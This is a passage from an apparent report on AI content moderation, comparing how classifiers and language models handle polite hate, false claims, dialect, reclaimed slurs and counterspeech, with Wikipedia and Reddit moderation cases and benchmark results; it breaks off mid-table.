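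Given the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism, with examples, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had an F1 of 0.57. It reached 0.66, the best result of any model tested, when the researchers told it to check for features such as sarcasm, quotation and the writer's attitude, and then took the majority of 30 answers. Critics think some of the definition's examples treat criticism of Israel as antisemitic, so people who reject the definition would count some of the errors differently.

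The models made mistakes in both directions, and the researchers' examples show that a single word could mislead them. The models labelled some posts antisemitic merely because the posts contained an offensive term or a stereotype, and flagged one where a typo had turned "likes" into a slur. Patel and colleagues also cite earlier research that found language models too sensitive when judging implicit hate. A language model can therefore miss a polite attack and also wrongly flag a post for containing words that often appear in rude ones.

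Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) ran the most realistic test in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They took representative samples from all the public tweets posted on one day in September 2022 and had trained native speakers of eight languages label 540,000 of them. Three people judged each tweet under Twitter's rule against hateful conduct. On average, only 0.29% of tweets were hateful, which makes detection much harder than in a dataset where a third of the examples are hateful.

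GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025, missed 16% of the intolerant memes and wrongly flagged 21% of the others. At the same error rates on 100,000 tweets, of which 290 were hateful, it would catch about 244 of the hateful tweets but also flag about 20,900 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct. The real false positive rate would probably be lower, because most tweets are nothing like the difficult memes, but it would have to be far lower for the model to be useful without human review.

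Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on the tweets, and it reached high recall only with very low precision. They also tested several classifiers, including Perspective's score for identity attacks, which is closer to substance than its toxicity score. None reached both high precision and high recall at any threshold. Most of the false alarms were tweets that were profane or aggressive but did not attack a protected group. Such tweets made up 38% of those that the classifiers ranked in the top 0.5% for hatefulness. The software was partly detecting tone even when the researchers used it to look for hate. OpenAI's newer, stronger models may do better, but hateful posts will still be rare.

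The classifiers were more useful for deciding what people should review first. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Out of 100,000 tweets, a team could read the top 3,200 and find about 145 of the 290 hateful ones. It would have to read about 50,000 random tweets to find as many. Reviewers would still read more than 20 tweets that weren't hateful for each one that was. These figures combine polite and rude hate speech, so the team could miss a larger share of the polite hateful tweets than of the rude ones.

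About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months after they appeared, including both subtle ones and some that openly called for mass violence. Hateful tweets were only slightly more likely to disappear than other tweets. Twitter was much more likely to remove scams and adult content, which suggests that it could enforce a rule when it chose to.

The researchers simulated a system in which software ranks new tweets by likely hatefulness and early popularity, and moderators review them in that order. With the number of moderators that Twitter reported, this system would have prevented about a quarter of exposure to hateful tweets, averaged over the six languages with staffing figures. Preventing 80% of the exposure in English would have cost an estimated 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. That estimate assumes that reviewers earn $20 an hour and act soon after a tweet appears,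 since a decision made months later protects few readers.

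## Courteous pseudoscience and false claims

False claims are harder for an AI moderator to detect than hostility. A hateful post, however polite, usually names a group and expresses ill will towards it, so the text contains evidence of the violation, whereas a false claim may contain no such evidence. "The journal retracted the paper in 2010" and "The journal reinstated the paper in 2010" have the same tone, and only someone who knows what the journal did can tell which is false.

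Vocabulary doesn't help much either. Hemphill's classifier could recognise Stormfront posts by phrases such as "anti-white", but the words "vaccine" and "autism" appear both in the false claim and in most corrections of it. A toxicity score therefore doesn't measure accuracy directly, though it could be an indirect sign of it if people who spread falsehoods were usually ruder than people who correct them. Critics of tone rules fear that the people spreading falsehoods can be the more courteous side and that courtesy protects them.

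### Wikipedia's civil POV pushers

Wikipedia's editors were arguing about this problem ten years before Perspective launched. Anyone can edit most articles, and editors are supposed to settle disagreements by discussion. Wikipedia's rules cover both how editors talk to one another and what articles may contain.

Wikipedia's civility policy covers tone. In *Editing restrictions/Civility restrictions*, a discussion of how to enforce it, editors describe the policy as a standard of conduct that matters because participants are peers, often anonymous, who know each other only through text. Volunteer administrators, who can block accounts and lock pages, can act against people who break the policy.

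The guideline on fringe theories covers substance. A fringe theory is an idea that departs significantly from the mainstream view in its field. Under CAPipedia's *Fringe theories*, another wiki's adapted copy of the guideline, editors should not give such an idea undue weight in an article about a mainstream subject. A notable enough idea can have its own article, but the article must explain how the idea relates to the majority view. Cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can occur near room temperature, has an article on these terms.

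An administrator can recognise an insult in seconds, but judging undue weight takes some knowledge of physics or medicine. In *Civil POV pushing*, Raul654 argued that Wikipedia has trouble with people who exploit this difference. A POV pusher keeps editing articles to favour one point of view (POV).

The essay's theory is that a patient advocate of a fringe idea can win by outlasting everyone else. The advocate politely asks for a change, an editor who knows the subject explains why the evidence doesn't support it, and a week later the advocate asks again. After months of this, some of the knowledgeable editors have left and another has called the advocate an idiot. Administrators punish the insult, which is easy to spot, and the advocate stays. Raul654, who served on Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, wrote that the committee had a "mixed record" with such users, which he attributed partly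 to its members avoiding content questions outside their expertise.

An AI moderator that reads one comment at a time would be even easier to exploit, because it would allow a long series of polite requests and flag the one rude reply.

### How the arbitrators ruled

The Arbitration Committee is a group of elected editors who make the final decisions in disputes about conduct. Several of its cases from 2007 to 2009 pitted advocates of fringe ideas against their critics. These cases only partly support the essay.

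*Martinphi-ScienceApologist*, a 2007 case before Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, concerned articles on the paranormal. ScienceApologist, a critic of pseudoscience, brought the case against Martinphi, whom he accused of personal attacks and tendentious editing. The committee found that Martinphi had used Wikipedia as a soapbox, threatened to disrupt it and made deliberately provocative edits. It also found that ScienceApologist had been uncivil, assumed bad faith, made personal attacks and misused a second account. The committee restricted both editors for a year, allowing administrators to ban Martinphi from pages he disrupted and to block ScienceApologist for incivility.

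The critic complained about a fringe advocate and was penalized for rudeness, which broadly fits the essay's argument. But the advocate, Martinphi, was penalized too, and he wasn't clearly the more polite of the two. One editor said that Martinphi rebuked newcomers so harshly that many avoided his articles, while Martinphi protested that people were calling him uncivil without proof. Raul654 wasn't a neutral observer either. Martinphi had accused him of abusing his administrator powers, and Raul654 recused himself from the case.

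In March 2009, the critic, ScienceApologist, received a three-month ban from all of Wikipedia, according to the *Arbitration report* (2009) in The Signpost, the site's volunteer newspaper. A six-month ban from the topic would restart when the site-wide ban ended.

The cold fusion cases had the opposite outcome. The Signpost reported that the committee banned an editor called Pcarbonn from the subject for a year in December 2008. In the discussion of proposed rulings, another editor had argued that Pcarbonn was on Wikipedia mainly to advocate a fringe view and to "fix" scientists' neglect of cold fusion (Wikipedia, 2008).

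A second case followed within a year. Abd, an editor, said he had studied cold fusion for five months and bought the reference books. His messages on the article's talk page were so long that his opponents called them "walls of text". William M. Connolley, an administrator, banned him from the page in June 2009. Connolley also banned one of Abd's opponents at the same time, "mostly an effort to achieve symmetry", although he thought Abd had done most of the harm. Abd took the matter to arbitration.

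In *Cold fusion 2* (2009), Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee found that Abd had edited the cold fusion article tendentiously and that his style of discussion made it hard for others to work with him. It banned him from Wikipedia for three months and from the topic of cold fusion for a year. Connolley lost his administrator powers because the committee found that he had repeatedly used them in disputes in which he was involved, not because he was rude. All four of the committee's examples came from disputes over other subjects. The committee also admonished Abd for making personal attacks during the case, so even here the fringe advocate was not consistently polite.

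The committee sanctioned all three advocates of fringe ideas in these cases. That counts against the claim that courteous advocates usually go unpunished, at least once a dispute reaches the committee. The cases can't show how many knowledgeable editors gave up before anyone asked for a ruling, which is the larger part of Raul654's complaint. Stopping a determined editor also took a long time. Abd repeatedly broke his restrictions after 2009, and an administrator finally blocked him indefinitely in June 2011 for using a second account to evade a ban.

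The arbitrators did all this without deciding whether cold fusion works. One of them, Coren, voted to hear the 2009 case only if it dealt strictly with behaviour. The committee also stated that people acting in good faith may still face sanctions if they are disruptive, so it looked at months of Abd's edits and didn't have to decide whether he was sincere.

An AI moderator could do something similar only with access to an account's history, because no single polite message reveals the pattern.

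### Holocaust denial on r/AskHistorians

The moderators of r/AskHistorians, the Reddit forum where historians answer questions, took a more direct approach. Gilbert (2023) writes that the forum's early members relied on social norms to maintain quality. As the forum grew, readers began to upvote comments that denied the Holocaust or the genocide of American Indians, or that repeated the myth of the Lost Cause, which romanticises the Confederacy. Upvotes move a comment up the page, so these falsehoods became more prominent.

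Much of the denial was polite. Johannes Breit, one of the moderators, described the main technique in a *Slate* article excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Here's One Path Forward for Facebook* (2018). Deniers who are "just asking questions" phrase a talking point as though they sincerely wanted an answer. One might write, "I'm new to this subject and mean no offence, but how could the camps have killed so many people in the time they had?" The moderators ban denial immediately, however courteous it is. According to a summary of Breit's *The AskHistorians Subreddit Banned Holocaust Deniers, and Facebook Should Too* (2018), he thinks that tolerating such questions in the name of free speech helps deniers mislead the public.

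Breit argues that a denier, unlike someone who is merely mistaken, gains from an argument even when someone produces the evidence, because readers see an established fact treated as an open question. Patient rebuttal therefore gives the denier more of what he wants.

This approach is weakest at telling deniers from sincere people, since a pupil who has just seen a denialist video might ask about the camps in the same words as a denier. Another moderator, Andrés Pertierra, says in Community Signal's *No Room for Holocaust Deniers* that it is "actually very easy" to tell who is only pretending to ask. He may be right, but moderators get little feedback on these judgments, because a pupil banned for an honest question will probably just leave without the moderators learning of their mistake.

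Metabunk, a forum for debunking conspiracy theories, has almost the opposite policy. Its *Politeness Policy* is a tone rule that applies to rude remarks whether or not they are true. The moderator openly enforces it more strictly against debunkers than against believers, explaining that censoring believers often looks impolite and so backfires, and that believers' insults don't help their case anyway.

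Metabunk's purpose is to change believers' minds, which only works if they stay and talk, and it has plenty of debunkers to answer them. Readers come to r/AskHistorians for reliable history, and a denier's polite question makes that harder to find. A newspaper's comment section is closer to r/AskHistorians, because many parents will read the measles thread but few will stay to argue.

### Outrage and misinformation

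Some evidence also links falsehood with anger. *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (McLoughlin et al., 2024) examined more than a million links shared on Facebook and about 44,500 tweets, and included two experiments with 1,475 people. Links to unreliable news sources provoked more outrage than links to trustworthy ones. Outrage increased sharing of misinformation at least as much as sharing of reliable news, and people were more willing to share outrageous misinformation without reading it first.

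The study mainly concerns the outrage that a story provokes in its audience, which for Facebook the researchers measured by counting angry reactions. It is therefore weak evidence that a moderator that removed angry posts would remove more falsehood than truth. A calm headline can also provoke outrage. "Hospital records show that doctors concealed vaccine deaths" contains no insult or profanity, but if the claim were false, it would still enrage many people who believed it. A toxicity classifier would probably give the headline a low score and the furious replies high ones, including replies from people pointing out that the records don't exist. The researchers also classified stories by the reliability of the outlet, so the result doesn't describe individual claims.

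Studies that compare the tone of the people involved have produced mixed results. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) covers 56 days around the network's public opening in February 2024. The researchers counted a news site as unreliable if NewsGuard, which rates news outlets, scored it 30 or lower out of 100, and they measured the toxicity of posts with the classifier Detoxify. They found no significant relationship between how toxic users were and whether they shared unreliable sources.

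That null result is weak evidence. Only 0.08% of posts linked to an unreliable site, and ten accounts posted 62% of those links, so a modest relationship would have been hard to detect. The method also misses any falsehood that a user types without a link, such as the courteous one in the measles thread.

Two studies of online disputes over COVID-19 differ on which side is more toxic. *Dynamics of online hate and misinformation* (Cinelli et al., 2021) analysed more than a million Italian comments on YouTube videos and found that users loyal to reliable channels were more toxic on average than users loyal to questionable ones. Both groups were more toxic when they commented on the other side's videos. However, *Aggressive behaviour of anti-vaxxers and their toxic replies in English and Japanese* (Miyazaki et al., 2022) found that vaccine opponents on Twitter wrote more toxic replies than other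 users did.

The setting may explain some of the difference. Someone who goes to an opponent's page to argue is likely to be angrier than someone chatting with friends, regardless of who has the facts right. If so, a site couldn't assume that a pattern found on YouTube would hold in its own comments.

### What anger reveals about one comment

Even if a site found a strong link between anger and falsehood, it wouldn't follow that an angry comment is probably false. Suppose 4% of 1,000 comments about vaccines make false claims, and 30% of those comments are angry, compared with 15% of the others. Then only 12 of the 156 angry comments, or about 8%, would make false claims.

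| | False | Not false |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 12 | 144 |
| Calm | 28 | 816 |

Of the 156 angry comments, only 12, or about 8%, are false. A moderator that removed every angry comment would delete 144 acceptable comments to catch those 12, and would leave up 28 of the 40 false ones. Knowing that a comment is angry doubles the chance that it is false, from about 4% to 8%, but that chance is still low.

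Even a much stronger link between anger and falsehood would not make tone a reliable basis for removing comments. If 90% of false comments were angry, compared with 15% of acceptable ones, a rule against anger applied to 40 false and 960 acceptable comments would catch 36 of the false ones but also delete 144 acceptable ones, so four out of five removals would be mistakes.

A writer's anger is also useful evidence about a claim mainly when nobody has checked the claim yet. "The vaccine does not cause autism" is true whether the writer is calm or furious, so a moderator with access to the medical evidence gains almost no further information from the writer's tone. A site with one fact-checker could reasonably put posts that are provoking unusual outrage at the front of the queue, particularly if outrage makes people share them faster. It would still need to check the calm posts, and it shouldn't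 judge a post true or false by its place in the queue.

### What a rule against false claims needs

A substance rule needs a standard of evidence that users can read. Under Wikipedia's fringe guideline, editors judge an idea by how much support it has among scholars in its field. An editor who knows little physics can check this by comparing an article with published reviews, which is easier than checking whether the idea is true. This standard does not resolve the objection about who decides what is false.

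The rule also has to allow for changes in the evidence. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made. In May it stopped, citing ongoing investigations into the virus's origin. Posts removed in the meantime had broken a rule that the company had since dropped. A site can limit the damage by dating its rules and recording which clause it used for each decision. If a clause changes, software can then find and restore the affected comments.

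Breit distinguishes historians, who revise accepted accounts by interpreting the sources, including new ones, from deniers, who twist what the sources show. A rule for the measles thread could use the same idea: "Mark a comment that states as fact a claim the attached guidance calls false. Do not mark a comment that accurately describes research published after the date of the guidance." The date matters because the autism claim came from a paper in a medical journal. Without the date, a reader could qualify for the exception by citing the retracted paper as "research". Someone would still have to check that the comment describes the new study accurately.

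Moderators don't always need to remove a false claim. Wikipedia's fringe guideline allows an article to describe cold fusion at length as long as it also tells readers what most physicists think of it. A newspaper could similarly put a short correction under a comment that makes a false claim.

Having that option changes how sure the moderator needs to be. Let *p* be the probability that a comment is false, and suppose that wrongly removing a comment and leaving a false one alone are equally bad, with a cost of 1 each. Suppose also that a wrongful correction does a tenth as much harm as a wrongful removal, and that a correction prevents half the harm of a false claim. These figures are invented too. The expected costs are:

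- leave the comment alone: *p*
- add a correction: 0.1(1 − *p*) + 0.5*p*
- remove the comment: 1 − *p*

A correction is the best choice when *p* is between about 17% and 64%. Below that range, doing nothing is better, and above it, removal is better. The range would be narrower if corrections worked less well or if wrongful ones embarrassed people more. The site would also have to pay someone to write the corrections, though it could write one for each common claim and reuse it.

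Corrections are least effective against the people Breit describes. Someone who wants readers to think the Holocaust is open to debate may welcome a correction under their comment, because it makes the exchange look like a debate. A supplement seller who has pasted the same claim into forty threads won't read the corrections. Sites need to act on such accounts' record of conduct, as Wikipedia's arbitrators did with Abd, but preferably faster than the two years that case took.

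## Angry, quoted and dialect speech wrongly flagged

Moderators also make the opposite mistake and flag harmless comments. Some of these comments, such as the angry correction in the measles thread, do break a tone rule. Others are neither rude nor harmful, so no sensible rule would prohibit them, but software flags them because the writer names a minority, uses a dialect or quotes something in order to condemn it. Most of the evidence dates from before 2025 and concerns systems that many sites are now replacing, so it is a better guide to how these mistakes arise than to how common they are today.

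### Identity words and ordinary news words

A classifier learns which words tend to appear in comments that people have labeled toxic. If most training comments containing "gay" are insults, the model can improve its predictions by raising the toxicity score of every comment with that word, including "My brother is gay and he's getting married in June." Jigsaw altered Perspective to reduce this bias and measured the effect with simple sentences such as "I am gay."

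Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* that the bias remained in other sentences. They put each of 2,671 words from the transcripts of three American news programmes into five neutral sentences, such as "We wrote WORD on the page" and "Did he say WORD?" About 50 inoffensive words raised at least one sentence's toxicity score to 0.5 or more. They included "gay", "Muslim", "Jew" and "women", as well as words that journalists need to report violence, such as "killed", "rape" and "shooting". "Brain" was also among them, for no obvious reason. Another 325 words, including "baby", "church" and "she", stayed below 0.5 but scored clearly higher than ordinary vocabulary.

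Perspective's scores depended on more than the presence of offensive words. The researchers also tried 65 offensive words in the same harmless sentences, and only about half of the words produced a score of 0.5 or higher in any sentence.

The researchers then compared Perspective with human judgments of the programmes. Their assistants rated 219 excerpts, each about 200 words long, for qualities such as rudeness and hostility. They found *PBS NewsHour* the most civil, followed by MSNBC's *The Rachel Maddow Show* and then Fox News's *Hannity*. Perspective scored PBS as slightly more toxic than MSNBC. It missed much of Maddow's sarcasm, and more of the PBS excerpts contained the words that raise its scores. In one PBS excerpt, a woman who had suffered sexual abuse called her abusers disgusting. In another, a teacher whose school had experienced a shooting said that arming teachers was the stupidest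 idea she had ever heard.

Still, of the excerpts that people rated civil or borderline, only one scored above 0.5. In a 200-word passage, the words around "Muslim" or "killed" usually kept the score low. A ten-word comment gives a classifier much less context, so the bias is probably worse in comment sections than it was in these excerpts.

A site can measure the effect of identity words by comparing its false positive rate for comments about a group with its rate for comments that mention no group. If a moderator wrongly flags 9% of harmless comments about Muslims and 3% of harmless comments about gardening, the difference of six percentage points is probably due to the subject. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) defines the problem this way and applies the measure to five moderation services and nine groups.

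### African American English

Many Black Americans speak African American English, and people write it on social media to signal cultural identity. Some of its everyday phrases contain words that outsiders consider rude. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "I saw his ass yesterday", which just means "I saw him yesterday." Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 0.95 and the second 0.06.

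Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary, then counted how often the classifiers wrongly flagged tweets in each dialect.

| Tweets wrongly flagged | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| As offensive (smaller collection) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
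| As abusive (larger collection) | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Overall accuracy hid this problem, because the first classifier was right about 94% of the tweets in African American English and only 88% of those in white-aligned English. It wrongly flagged nearly half of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, but there were too few of these to lower its accuracy much. That error rate and the 94% accuracy together imply that workers had labelled at least 88% of the African American English tweets "offensive".

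The 46% figure doesn't apply to everyday conversation. The smaller collection came from searching Twitter for terms in a hate speech database, so even its inoffensive tweets were more likely than most to contain a suspicious word. When Sap and colleagues ran the same classifier on a much broader collection, it gave tweets in African American English an average 39% probability of being offensive, compared with 19% for tweets in white-aligned English. Nobody had labelled those tweets as offensive or inoffensive, so the comparison shows unfair treatment only if tweets in the two dialects are equally likely to be offensive, as the researchers assumed.

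Swear words and slurs explain only part of classifiers' bias against African American English. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) found this bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of tweets. The bias usually shrank when the researchers compared only tweets containing the same suspicious keyword, but it didn't disappear.

Some of the bias comes from the people who label the data. Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers, three-quarters of whom said they were white, to judge 1,351 tweets. When workers saw only the text, they judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers. The figure fell to 33.1% when the researchers pointed out the dialect and to 30.1% when the researchers asked workers to think about the writer's likely race. The experiment doesn't show which answers were right, and some workers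 may have called fewer tweets offensive to avoid seeming prejudiced.

*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as racist, while their own race made no difference to these ratings. A site that hired a more racially diverse group of annotators might therefore end up with much the same labels.

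Developers have tried to remove the bias during training. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) describes a classifier trained to recognise toxic text while being penalised for relying on signs of dialect. The paper reports fewer false positives for African American English with little loss of performance. A language-model moderator could also follow a narrower rule that only forbids insulting other participants or swearing at them, so it wouldn't need to guess anyone's race. "I saw his ass yesterday" would be allowed under that rule, although it would break a rule against profanity.

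### Drag queens and reclaimed slurs

Friends sometimes insult one another as a joke, and members of a minority may use a slur about themselves to make it less hurtful. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a study in which Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) scored the tweets of prominent American drag queens for toxicity. They found that a significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored higher than those of white nationalists, and they attributed this to what linguists call mock impoliteness. Drag queens trade insults partly to learn to cope with hostility from outsiders, but a classifier that analyses only the text can mistake the practice for real hostility.

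These scores may accurately measure vocabulary. A drag queen who greets her friends as "bitches" uses ruder words than a white nationalist who writes measured essays about birth rates, and Hemphill found that white supremacists on Stormfront rarely swore. The problem is much bigger when a site treats a toxicity score as a measure of hostility, because the site would remove the greeting and keep the essay.

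Newer systems do somewhat better on these examples. *Existing 'toxicity' metrics and content moderators*, an undated web page, describes a retest of the leading toxicity models on 20 examples from the drag queen paper. Ten were harmless replies that Perspective had wrongly flagged, and ten were polite but hateful statements that it had missed. The testers still found the set difficult, but a language model given a definition of hate speech was right about 70–80% of the time. The examples were in the set because Perspective had failed on them, so almost any other system would have looked better.

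Sabadin and colleagues also describe a larger test with HateCheck, a set of short sentences written to probe hate speech detectors. In 2021, its creators tested four systems, two of them commercial, on sentences that used a slur harmlessly, such as "We fought hard for queer rights." The systems classified only 18% to 40% of these sentences correctly, but they handled harmless profanity, such as "That's a great fucking idea", almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues think the systems' training data included plenty of friendly swearing but few harmless uses of slurs. If so, adding more examples could fix part of the problem.

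More examples would not help with sentences whose meaning depends on who is speaking. The same slur may be affectionate from a friend and threatening from a stranger. A moderator could look for other evidence, such as whether the two people often talk and whether the target joined in, but it would have to read more of their conversations.

### Corrections that repeat the claim

People often have to repeat a statement to argue against it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether software can distinguish using hateful or false language from mentioning it. The study used counterspeech, meaning replies that oppose such language. Some were replies that experts had written to hateful statements. Others answered false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and came from social media or were written by recruited participants.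 On average, a reply repeated a string of three or four words from the post it answered.

Perspective flagged 20% of the replies to hate speech as toxic. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies as hateful and 10.2% of the corrections of misinformation as misinformation. A classifier built to detect fake news wrongly flagged 98% of the corrections, apparently because it classified them by subject, regardless of what the writer said about it.

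The researchers also asked the language models whether each text used the problematic words or mentioned them. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 4.5% of the replies for which it answered this question correctly, compared with 15.8% of those for which it answered incorrectly. This suggests that confusion between use and mention caused many of the false positives, although some replies may have been harder to understand in general.

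GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of replies that defended Jews but only about 1% of those that defended women or migrants. It also made mistakes on 25% of corrections that put the claim in quotation marks, compared with 10% of other corrections. Writers who quote exactly tend to repeat harsher language, because the quotation marks distance them from it.

The models made fewer mistakes on blunt corrections. Words such as "lying", "fake" and "misleading" were more common in the corrections the models accepted, while "please" was more common in those they wrongly flagged. A toxicity classifier would tend to treat these words the opposite way. Under a rule against misinformation, the angry correction in the measles thread might therefore be less likely to be wrongly flagged than a tactful version, because its author so obviously rejects the claim.

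Gligorić and colleagues then explained the distinction to GPT-4 in the prompt. They defined use and mention, said that mentioning harmful language does not make a text harmful, gave examples, and told the model to decide first whether the writer was using or mentioning the words.

| GPT-4's prompt | Replies to hate wrongly flagged | Hateful texts caught | Corrections wrongly flagged | False claims caught |
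|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.9% | 80.0% | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| Teaches use and mention | 1.6% | 77.6% | 4.2% | 89.6% |

If a site received 100 corrections and 100 false claims, the longer prompt would prevent about 6 wrongful flags but let through about 2.4 more false claims. The longer prompt would be worth using unless missing a false claim was more than about 2.5 times as bad as wrongly flagging a correction. A site that gets several false claims for every correction would have less reason to use it.

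People find the distinction difficult too. In one of the paper's examples of a post that spreads misinformation, the writer describes a South African judge who called COVID-19 vaccines satanic, then says, "These delusions may start in US, they spread through the world." The writer appears to condemn the judge's claim. If so, the post belongs with the corrections, and a model that correctly called it harmless would have been marked wrong.

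Human reviewers can repeat the software's mistake. In August 2021, an Indigenous artist in North America posted a picture of a beaded belt on Facebook, made in response to the discovery of unmarked graves at a former residential school for Indigenous children in Canada. The belt was titled "Kill the Indian/Save the Man", a phrase once used to justify such schools. Facebook's software flagged the post as possible hate speech. A reviewer removed it, and a second reviewer rejected the artist's appeal. The company restored the post only after its Oversight Board, an independent panel that reviews moderation decisions, took up the case. The board ruled that the removal was wrong and described the post as counterspeech.

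### Counterspeech that is hostile

Confusion between use and mention can't explain every high score. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, studied replies to people who used hate speech in their first comment on one of 104 hateful Reddit forums. They used a language model to find the counterspeech, then checked a sample of its selections and found that about 81% were correct.

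Perspective scored these replies 88% higher on average than other replies in the same forums, excluding hate speech, which scored higher still. To test whether people who opposed hate were getting high scores for quoting it, the researchers removed quotations, replaced common slurs with neutral words and scored the replies again. The averages barely changed, so the counterspeech itself was probably often rude. Other words that raise scores, such as the names of religious groups, remained and may account for some of the difference.

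Expert-written replies are therefore a poor guide to the replies a moderator will see. An expert might answer a claim about Jewish greed by explaining its medieval origins, while an angry Reddit user might call the person who made it a moron. Software that applied a tone rule without error would flag the second reply, so a site that adopted the rule would remove some opposition to hate speech.

The study by Hickey and colleagues gives only limited evidence on what such a site would lose. They matched 16,513 sets of three similar newcomers: one who got counterspeech, one who got another kind of reply and one who got none. Receiving counterspeech lowered a newcomer's estimated chance of posting in another thread on the forum by about two percentage points. The effect was the same when the researchers left out the toxic counterspeech. The toxic replies alone had no statistically significant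 effect on whether newcomers stayed, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one. More toxic replies did attract more toxic responses in the same thread. People who left may have kept their beliefs and moved to another forum.

### People describing racism

Someone who reports a racist incident may need to mention race, repeat an insult and express anger in a few sentences. For example, a mother might write, "The man at number 12 called my son a monkey and told him to go back to Africa. I am sick of this street." The man made the insult, but a classifier might attribute the hostility to the mother.

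In 2024, researchers tested five widely used moderation algorithms, including then-recent language models, on real posts from a neighbourhood social network. The algorithms disproportionately flagged posts in which people described racism they had experienced, and so did human users. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who merely saw such a post suppressed took a more negative view of the community and of their own place in it.

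The researchers then presented the community's guidelines differently, and people of all political leanings became less likely to silence these accounts. A site could easily test a similar change, for instance by telling reviewers that describing discrimination is allowed even when the description is upsetting. The same sentence could go into a language model's instructions, though it might not help a model even if it helps people.

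Few studies of wrongful flags measure whether the flagged speech was accurate. Sap and colleagues asked whether tweets were offensive, and Hede and colleagues asked whether news excerpts were civil. Moderators usually can't check claims about everyday events either, such as what a neighbour shouted in the street. The corrections in the Gligorić study come closest to speech known to be accurate, since they oppose false claims, but a correction can still get other facts wrong. There is good evidence that software flags a lot of harmless speech, some of it angry, but nobody knows how much of that speech is accurate.

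Among comments that make checkable claims, a site could test whether its moderator removes them for their tone rather than for being false. It would take random samples of the comments the moderator removed and the comments it left up, rewrite each claim in neutral words, and give the claims to a fact-checker who doesn't know which sample they came from. The rewording is needed because the fact-checker might also be harder on rude people.

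### Recent tests

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues published a test of five freely available systems on HateCheck and its versions in other languages. Three of the systems were guard models, which developers mainly use to screen what people ask chatbots. The English test included 973 harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as counterspeech, reclaimed slurs and friendly profanity. It also included hateful sentences with no slurs, profanity or explicit insults.

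| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed |
|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, small version | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger version | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% |

The larger version of Qwen3Guard, a Chinese model from 2025, was much better than the word list at both tasks. Averaged over the harmless and hateful sentences, it was right about 83% of the time, compared with 99% for individual human annotators. The annotators had an advantage because HateCheck kept only English sentences on which most of them agreed. PolyGuard, also from 2025, caught almost all the hateful sentences but flagged most of the harmless ones.

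These percentages are far higher than a newspaper should expect, because HateCheck's creators wrote its sentences to be difficult. Sabadin and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested the guard models outside the models' intended task. They didn't test the strongest general language models. All three researchers have ties to a company that sells moderation software based on a different approach, so they have an interest in showing that existing systems react to wording, though they released their data and code.

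General models also disagree about who is attacking whom. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, its researchers Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes gave identical content to seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Perspective. Some systems flagged content that others accepted, and they disagreed most for certain demographic groups. The result doesn't show which system was right, and all seven are now old. But a site could run the same comparison on its own comments before switching moderation systems.

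Tests in other languages show why a site should never judge a moderator by its false positives alone. On Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, the larger Qwen3Guard flagged only 20% of the harmless sentences, its lowest rate in any of the 11 languages. But it also missed 77% of the hateful ones, its worst result, so it probably flagged fewer sentences because it handled romanized Hindi poorly. PolyGuard did worse on Arabic than on English by both measures, flagging 69% of the harmless Arabic sentences and missing 16% of the hateful ones.

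## Whether AI models can judge substance apart from tone

A two-score rule works only if the moderator's judgment of substance stays the same when a comment's tone changes. Many older systems missed polite hostility and flagged harmless swearing, possibly because they relied on rude words. Since 2025, several research teams have tested newer models by asking them separate questions about the same content.

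### Surface wording, intent and instructions

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, ran the most direct test. Most test collections have a single "unsafe" label that covers many kinds of violation, so a model can agree with the label without having applied any particular rule. The researchers instead wrote three rules and gave them to the models one at a time:

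- The surface rule forbids sensitive expressions, such as offensive, violent or sexual words, when they are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant. It allows a mild or passing swear word.
- The intent rule forbids expressing, endorsing or encouraging harmful behaviour. It allows quoting or criticising such behaviour.
- The instructions rule forbids practical guidance for doing harm. It allows someone to ask for guidance, as long as the text doesn't contain any.

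The surface rule resembles a tone rule, although it also covers explicit words that a writer might use politely. The other two rules concern substance, but neither depends on whether a claim is true.

Nobody had labelled existing comments under these rules, so the researchers derived labels in two steps. First, they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score each text from 0 to 10 on six factors, without giving it the rules.

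| Factor | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| f1 | The text is full of sensitive expressions |
| f2 | The subject is closely related to harm |
| f3 | The author supports, wants or encourages what the text describes |
| f4 | The text gives steps or methods |
| f5 | The text contains vivid, concrete detail |
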